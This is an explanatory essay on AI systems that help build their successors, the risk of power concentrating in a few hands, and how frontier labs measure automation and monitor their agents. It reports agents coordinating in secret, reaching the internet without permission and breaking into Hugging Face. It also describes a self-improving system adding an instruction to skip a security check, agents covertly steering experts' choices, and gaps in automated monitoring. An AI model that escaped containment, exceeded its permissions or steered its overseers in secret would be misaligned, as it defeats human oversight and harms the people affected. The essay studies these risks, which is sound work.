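# Who controls AI systems that improve themselves, and how the public can keep that power in view

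## What are self-improving AI and concentration of power?

Self-improving AI is AI that contributes to changing itself or to building its successor. Power is concentrated when a few actors can decide matters for many others, who can no longer check or remove them. The two are now connected because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, use their existing systems for much of the work of making new ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this could compress years of AI progress into months or less, a speed-up known as an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think it could severely weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government now exert on one another, but they stress how much about it remains uncertain.

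### Models, agents and internal deployment

Current AI systems such as Claude or ChatGPT are built on a model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called *weights*. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training means finding good values for them. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next few letters with what really comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After many rounds, the model can write fluent prose and code. In later stages, it attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises, and the training program shifts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Engineers don't set the weights by hand, and no one can yet reliably tell from the weights what the model will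 do in a new situation, so developers find out mostly by testing.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older and more general definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which says that a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with experience. Somebody has to pick the tasks and the measure, and in conventional machine learning a human designer does this.

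A frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with that file and enough compute (the hardware and the time to run it) can start as many copies as the hardware can support. This is one reason disputes about power in AI are so often about who holds the weights.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, whereas a simple chatbot answers and waits. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, describes a task the company gave its model Claude after a routine upgrade began to crash tens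 of thousands of training jobs. An engineer supplied a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company says it would normally take two to three days.

In that example, Claude was working inside the company that made it. This is called *internal deployment*, and it often begins long before the public gets access to a model. Apollo Research warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage, for instance if a model tries to corrupt the training of its successor.

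### Three things that people call "self-updating"

The most modest is a system that changes itself while in use. Usually the change goes into stored notes, the system's memory, or into its *prompt*, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Pu and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested code. It detects the habit, drafts an instruction to run the tests first, tries the instruction out on other tasks, and keeps it. The agent now behaves differently although not one weight has moved. Systems of this sort exist. Researchers have also built some that alter their own weights from experience, but Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, still treats sophisticated systems with that ability as a future possibility in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*

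AI can also help people build its successor without changing itself, by writing training code, running experiments and looking for faults. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. AI now does more of the work, though. Anthropic says its staff once wrote everything themselves, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then used agents that edited whole files. Its agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

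*Recursive self-improvement* is the full loop, in which each AI system designs and builds a better successor with little or no human work. Zittrain likens it to asking an AI to create a better child, then asking that child to create a child of its own. He adds that someone has to define "better", and that each generation might refine that definition, so descendants a few generations later could differ greatly from anything their makers had in mind.

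In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of an AI system that autonomously develops its own successor, "We are not there yet". But companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. Fortune reports that some apply it to any feedback from AI on a model's improvement, and by that standard it is years old. Pu and colleagues use another definition. They write *h* for what a system does, *B* for the rules by which it learns what to do, and *U* for the procedure that revises those rules. In each cycle, *B* and new experience produce a new *h*; then *U* and feedback produce a new *B* and, in the recursive case, a new *U*. The coding agent that told itself to run tests changed only *h*. It would have changed *B* if it had revised the rule for choosing its training examples. It would have changed *U* if it had replaced its way of inventing such rules, say by searching through several candidates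 instead of making one simple adjustment, and then relied on the new method. Pu and colleagues call only this last kind of change recursive, and a person may still approve every step. Small research systems already revise their own improvement procedure in this way, so a headline that recursive self-improvement has begun and a company's statement that it has not can both be true.

The idea of self-improving AI is much older than the systems. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human abilities and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He expected them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing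 machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### A scale for the work that AI does

AI systems range widely, from those that help people to those that work alone, and *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, tries to mark positions on that range. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI found its entries far too broad for AI research and development (AI R&D), which spans everything from ideas and code to training, testing and release. So it listed more than sixty tasks of its own and rated each from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI does. Anthropic has since used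 the scale to measure its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where the levels run from AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

The table below shows one everyday job, finding out why a training run keeps crashing, at each of the six levels. The middle column condenses Epoch AI's descriptions, and the examples are illustrative.

| Level | Who does what | The crashing training run |
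|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1 | AI is handy now and then, but the work stays the same | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | AI speeds up parts; a human drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that charts the crashes; she checks it and makes the diagnosis |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction | AI tests the suspects she names; she picks the next test and pieces the answer together |
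| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a broad request; a human supervises and approves | She writes "find out why this crashes and fix it", then approves the repair |
| AL5 | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs the fault and restarts the run; nobody asked it to |

Epoch AI admits that such ratings are quite subjective, and that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would miss. The scale is also an incomplete guide to power because it measures labour. At AL4 a person approves the output, and the rating is the same whether she studied it for a day or clicked a button. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D by August 2026, and AL5 for none of the work measured, but these figures don't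 show how much of the decision-making passed to Claude along with the work.

### Power, and who really decides

Power over people is the ability to decide what happens to them, with or without their agreement. A check on power is anything that lets others refuse, correct or remove whoever holds it, such as a court order, an election, a board vote, a rival firm that customers can turn to, or employees who will not carry out an instruction. Refusal by employees gets less attention than it should, because rulers and executives have always needed many people to cooperate. Chan and colleagues observe that automating key state functions could reduce the human support someone needs to seize or consolidate power. In their view, the existing checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Even a very rich company does not hold concentrated power in this sense if a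 court can reverse its decisions and its customers can leave.

Someone can have the right to make a decision without controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, builds a theory on the distinction between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, a research manager may have to approve every experiment but lack the time and knowledge to assess her staff's proposals. If she signs them all anyway, she has formal authority, but the staff who write the proposals have real authority.

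In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager and a subordinate face several possible projects, some so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The manager's effort gives her a probability *E* of learning which project suits her best, and the subordinate's effort gives him a probability *e* of learning which suits him best. If she knows, she decides. If only he knows, he proposes a project, and she accepts if their interests overlap enough for her to expect a gain. His choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose he always has a proposal ready, so *e* is 1, and she can fully investigate nine proposals a week. If ten arrive each week, he decides one in ten. If ninety arrive, he decides nine in ten, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

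AI agents can very quickly add to the amount of code that people have to review. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has risen, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. This may well improve the code. Looking back at past incidents on its claude.ai service, Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. But if people come to approve whatever the AI author and the AI reviewer agree on, they no longer have real authority over those changes, even if the code is good.

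The manager can still read a sample of the proposals, judge results instead of proposals, stop the work, or keep the choice of goals for herself. Anthropic says its staff are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, so people may keep real authority over the direction of research after they lose it over the details. The 1997 model describes human subordinates. When the subordinate is an AI system, its proposals reflect its training, so some of the real authority may belong to whoever chose what that training rewarded.

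That makes the leaders of AI companies obvious candidates for outsized power, since they hold the weights and the compute and decide who may use a model and for what. Governments can compel companies by law, and they command the armies and police forces that might use AI systems. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that a government could use badly drafted controls to slow every developer except a favourite. A *deployer*, a company or public body that puts an AI system to use, has a narrower power, but it can affect a person just as much. A benefits office, for example, chooses whether its system may only draft letters or may also refuse claims. AI systems can have real authority too, even though they hold no office and sign no contracts, because authority requires only that their choices prevail.

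### Power in human hands and loss of control

People have delegated a decision to an AI system if they can still take it back. *Loss of control* means that no human can reliably direct, correct or stop the system. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Some of them coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues take the incident as a warning that more capable systems might keep operating outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain.

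Concentration of power in human hands is nearly the opposite of losing control of an AI system, because the system still obeys, but only a few people. One way to tell the two apart is to ask who could have the system switched off tomorrow. Power is concentrated if only a small group that answers to nobody could do it, and control is lost if no one could. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. Restricting access to the weights to a few trusted staff makes theft harder but gives those staff more power. An AI workforce that followed every order would end the fear of disobedient machines, but it would also replace employees who might refuse an order.

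Both dangers nonetheless come from the same loop. As AI systems take over AI R&D, fewer people take part in it. That reduces human oversight of the systems, because fewer people are there to notice faults, and it weakens a check on the company's leaders, because fewer employees can object, resign or talk to a journalist. A faster pace makes this worse, because courts and legislatures do not speed up along with AI development. But Chan and colleagues also say that AI could accelerate safety research, and that it could help preserve checks on power if many people had capable systems.

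Both dangers can also be inherited. Pu and colleagues recount an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on Hyperagents, a research system that rewrites both a working agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters tampered with the tests that guided the improvement, and the system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. An unintended harmful habit or a deliberately planted hidden loyalty could pass from one generation of AI systems to the next in the same way.

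## How much of AI development has been handed to AI systems?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI agents now write most of the code and other AI systems check nearly everything those agents do, but people still make the largest decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this gradual transfer of work, review and decisions from people to AI agents *handoff*. The paper defines handoff as complete once agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any part of that development. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested automated monitors for both companies. Nearly all the paper's numbers come from the companies themselves, and each company counts differently.

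### The work

Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, the shared store of code that its systems run on, before the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company announcement that the share was above 90 per cent in November. For the May figure, Anthropic counted the lines that went into production and that its tools could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this count conservative because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

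A line of code counts as Claude's whether Claude wrote it from a one-sentence request or an engineer explained the whole design and sent back four drafts. Anthropic therefore also rates how independently Claude works. Mint reports that the company examined internal records, including staff messages on Slack, and placed the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The share that Claude "led" under a person's supervision, level AL4, rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude did at least large chunks under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work, and Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* points out that this figure includes the 26 per cent. So in about two-thirds of the work, Claude did large chunks while a person directed it closely.

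These ratings are less objective than a count of lines of code. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk. An average also doesn't show how the work is distributed. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the others. Anthropic would report about the same share in both cases, but in the second, some improvements to its AI would already go from start to finish without close human direction. Pistillo and colleagues warn that company-wide figures can conceal such projects.

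OpenAI measures running time instead, counting eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff had worked. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the ratio in the company's November update was 5.7, up from 0.5 at the start of the comparison. An agent that runs day and night puts in three workdays a day, so two such agents per researcher, rather than almost six, would be enough to pass 5.7.

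Running time is also a poor guide to results. An agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious fault. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that scientific output grew in proportion. Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a computer-checked answer to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. If they all worked throughout, that comes to 110,000 agent workdays for a single result.

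Success rates give a better idea of what agents can do alone. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions, as iXBT reports, that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which could explain part of the trend.

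In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had finished successfully over the previous six months. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with an uncertain outcome. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. If an engineer catches such a mistake and tells the agent to try again, she has done something important, but her work won't show up in a count of who wrote each line of code.

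### Why code is a poor measure of progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

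Work that nobody would otherwise have done accounts for some of the missing progress. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes are worth having, but the company would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they did not save it four years of research.

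The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits how much faster a project can go, a limit engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and AI makes the coding *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding takes 40 per cent of the time and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 65 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 1.5 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, work out what the results mean and choose what to try next.

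Experiments also use compute, and writing more code does not provide more of it. OpenAI says experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Use of its coding agent, Codex, rose at the same time, but the company's compute also grew significantly, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

Nobody has settled how much staff productivity would have to rise to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research interprets that estimate as a gain of about fortyfold and disputes it, guessing that progress would double if people's work went only about five times faster. A true fourfold gain would leave Anthropic far from doubling its pace if its own estimate is right, but close to doubling it if Redwood is right, in which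 case it matters a great deal whether the staff's productivity estimates are accurate.

Some later evidence suggests a speed-up. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, probably with help from the company's internal AI systems. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

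The share of code written by AI also becomes a less useful measure as it nears 100 per cent. Claude might write 95 per cent of the code at each of two companies, but in one it follows an engineer's instructions and in the other it also chooses the experiments. The second company would have handed over much more of its AI development.

### The review

Most of the checking of these agents' work is automated. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor examines each action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated monitor later checks the *transcripts*, the records of what the agents did. It flags one to two in every thousand, according to Business Today, or roughly 100,000 a week. These go to a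 further round of automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases then reach a person.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues work it out from these figures. If 100,000 flags represent one to two in every thousand transcripts, the total is between 50 million and 100 million a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of them.

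| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce transcripts | 50 to 100 million (inferred) | 100% |
| The automated monitor flags some | about 100,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| People read a few of those | about 50 | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues use a much more cautious figure, less than 0.01 per cent, which also fits OpenAI. They infer from OpenAI's reporting that its monitors passed on between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding agents' records for review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's rate, though the two companies may define a record or a review slightly differently.

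The one-in-a-million figure counts only the transcripts that people read as part of safety monitoring. It leaves out the automated monitors, which examine every action on this platform, the engineer who gave the agent its task and looks at the result, and ordinary code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes into the codebase. But the engineer and the reviewer usually aren't looking for misbehavior by the agent. A code reviewer checks whether the change works and is safe to merge. She may never find out that the agent tried something it shouldn't have along the way, because that would be in the transcript and not in the code.

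Reading 50 transcripts picked at random would tell Anthropic very little. Even if all 50 were clean, up to about 6 per cent of all transcripts could still contain a problem, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, which would mean millions of cases a week. It makes sense to let an automated system choose the most suspicious transcripts, but then people see only the kinds of behaviour that the system recognises as suspicious. If it misses some kind of misconduct entirely, staff could read a hundred times as many flagged transcripts and still never find it.

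The important unknown is therefore how much the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues say that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and that coverage is incomplete. Anthropic's figures are for one platform, and OpenAI claims to monitor only "most" deployment settings. Apollo Research has planted faults in records of agents' work to test whether the two companies' automated monitors would catch them. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated human review or the AI-written summaries that come before it, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

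People can respond quickly to a single alarm. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Many alarms at once would be harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks. As they concede, a company would surely move more staff to the task in an emergency, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

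### The decisions

As far as outsiders can tell, people still make the decisions with the largest consequences. These decisions are costly or hard to undo, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people make them, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. OpenAI likewise says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

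In their summary, though, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents. This doesn't follow, because a person still supervises and approves that work. In their more detailed account, Pistillo and colleagues themselves call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff.

The figure is better evidence that many smaller choices have passed to AI systems. When an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing, Claude also chooses which possible cause to test first and when it has enough evidence to stop. A few years ago the engineer would have made those choices herself. Few of them matter much on their own, but together they determine a good deal of what a company learns from its experiments and how soon.

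Larger research ideas still come mostly from people. High-level planning makes up a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write. iXBT reports that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions together with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought they were still better than the AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

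Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can choose their own experiments. In a project published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance by itself and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A fixed score is a large advantage because an agent can try one idea after another and keep whatever raises it. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

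Anthropic has also compared the research judgement of people and models. It took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed a model only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. It preferred the best model's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model the previous November. This sample favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Such a model might be very useful to a researcher who is stuck, but it would often choose worse than a researcher who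 is already on a good path.

Anthropic scored the agents' project against a fixed measure and let Claude judge the next steps. Human experts could set a harder test by giving agents the question behind an unpublished paper and having them do all the engineering and write up a study. The researchers who wrote the paper would know the question well, so they might reject a study whose experiments did not answer it, even if the code worked perfectly.

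Even if the agents' judgement remains weaker than people's, companies will have a growing incentive to hand over more decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude spends around 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input. If that is typical, making Claude infinitely fast would shorten a session by only a fifth, whereas removing the waiting would make it five times as fast. As agents get faster, people account for more of the remaining delay. A company worried about its rivals may find that delay hard to accept, even if it believes the people are doing something useful.

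OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, and the company says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Pistillo and colleagues therefore overstate at least OpenAI's plan when they say that frontier companies expect to finish handing AI development to AI systems between 2027 and 2028. Anthropic has said that it may require people to review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more of the work, but has not said which decisions.

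A requirement of this kind would guarantee people formal authority over those decisions, but not real authority. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested a version of this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence experts' research judgement, published by Anthropic. People made choices with help from an AI agent that was secretly assigned to favour one option. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they chose the option it favoured 86 per cent of the time.

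The size of the agents' influence is unclear because Pistillo and colleagues do not report how often people would have chosen the same options anyway. If people would otherwise have split evenly between two options, the agents changed the choices of 72 of every 100 people who would have chosen differently. If 80 per cent would have picked the favoured option anyway, that figure falls to 30. The trial suggests that someone able to give a company's agents a hidden preference could steer many of its decisions while the people who approved them believed the choice had been their own. It doesn't show that ordinary agents have hidden preferences, since the experimenters assigned these.

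## Could self-improvement turn a small lead into a lasting one?

As AI agents take over more research, a company's progress depends less on how many researchers it can hire and more on how many capable agents it can run. Those agents can help build better agents, so the first company to automate its research might pull away from the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes his remark, then tests whether a shortage of computing hardware would stop the process. He could be wrong because AI might not speed up AI research by much, or because rivals might keep up even if it does.

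### How the loop works

Suppose a company has enough compute to run 10,000 copies of a model that can do a research engineer's job. It sets them to work on reducing the compute each copy needs. If they halve it, the company can run 20,000 copies on the same hardware, and all of them can look for further reductions. The copies might instead find a better way to train the next model, which would make the company's AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Either way, the company gets more AI work out of the same compute. This ratio of work to compute is its *software efficiency*.

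Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens while working for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, and OpenAI would have to take much of the compute from its customers. Even if 20 million were a hundred times too high, OpenAI would still have 200,000 researchers.

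### When progress speeds up and when it fades

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research. If an AI workforce doubled in size but the next improvement also took twice as much work, progress would not speed up.

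The *returns to research effort*, written *r*, describe this balance. They are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work so far, doubles. Suppose that a company's compute stays fixed and AI does all its research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies that effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.

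But the company also has twice as many automated researchers after each doubling. They can do the same work in half the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last, and the pace of progress changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/*r*). If *r* is 1, the work required and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

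The table below shows three illustrative cases. In each, the first doubling takes four months, and ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | New work, compared with the last doubling | Time, compared with the last doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 2 weeks | about 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
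| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 19 months | about 8 years |

With an *r* of 1.5, the company ends up making progress ten times as fast as when it started, but with an *r* of 0.8, its progress slows to less than a fifth of its original pace, even though it has a thousand times as many researchers.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the paper's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If the first doubling took four months, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 33 months with an *r* of 1.2 and about 13 months with an *r* of 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, from 0.38 to 2.71 in another and from 1.07 to 3.21 in the third, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with progress that fades.

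Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months, starting from a first doubling of four and a half months. Their formula also includes how much faster a larger group of researchers makes discoveries, and the average they use implies that twice as many researchers would work about 2.6 times as fast. This seems inconsistent with their warning that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers were only twice as fast, and *r* stayed at the average of about 1.4, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. A rival would have less than two years in either case, so the difference hardly matters to it.

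A larger worry is that the estimates of *r* may be wrong. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize", and they call for experiments. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Their data come from years in which companies were adding compute quickly, so some of the progress that looks like better software may have depended on that added compute. In that case, *r* would be lower for a company whose compute stayed fixed. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's first and largest stage of training, and these could make the true figure higher.

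### Limits on the loop

The value of *r* already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The simple calculation leaves out the other things research needs, starting with compute for experiments.

Twenty million automated researchers would have to share the hardware a company already has. If 2,000 people now share its compute for experiments, each agent would get a ten-thousandth of a person's present share. Agents could make up for some of this by planning experiments more carefully, trying ideas on small models and dropping weak ones early. How much this would help depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

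Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies responded by buying far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that a company with abundant AI researchers could do without much extra compute. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing total compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They consider a software-driven intelligence explosion plausible under the first estimate and implausible under the second.

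Whitfill and Wu can't determine which it is from their data. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate by Epoch AI, that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say their estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

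A shortage of compute would not necessarily keep progress slow, either. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which compute is a bottleneck, with an elasticity a little over 0.8. Even then, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about thirty times faster, so a company could reach a tenfold pace before hitting that limit.

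Compute also affects which company gains most. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and check. Some are of little use without a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they use little. A rival with less compute could therefore copy an idea perfectly and still gain much less from it.

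A shortage of data could slow some kinds of AI progress much more than others. Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Progress in mathematics and programming depends less on that supply, because models can learn from their own attempts when a computer checks them. Much of AI research works the same way, since an agent can change a training program and see within hours whether the result improved. In biology, an agent may have to wait for laboratory results. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, than in the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A company might gain a huge lead in programming but only a modest one in drug design.

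Progress could also be uneven within AI research, in which case Amdahl's law would limit gains in training efficiency as well as project speed. If two processes each use half the compute, making one a hundred times more efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress is fast for a while and then stalls until agents learn to improve the other process.

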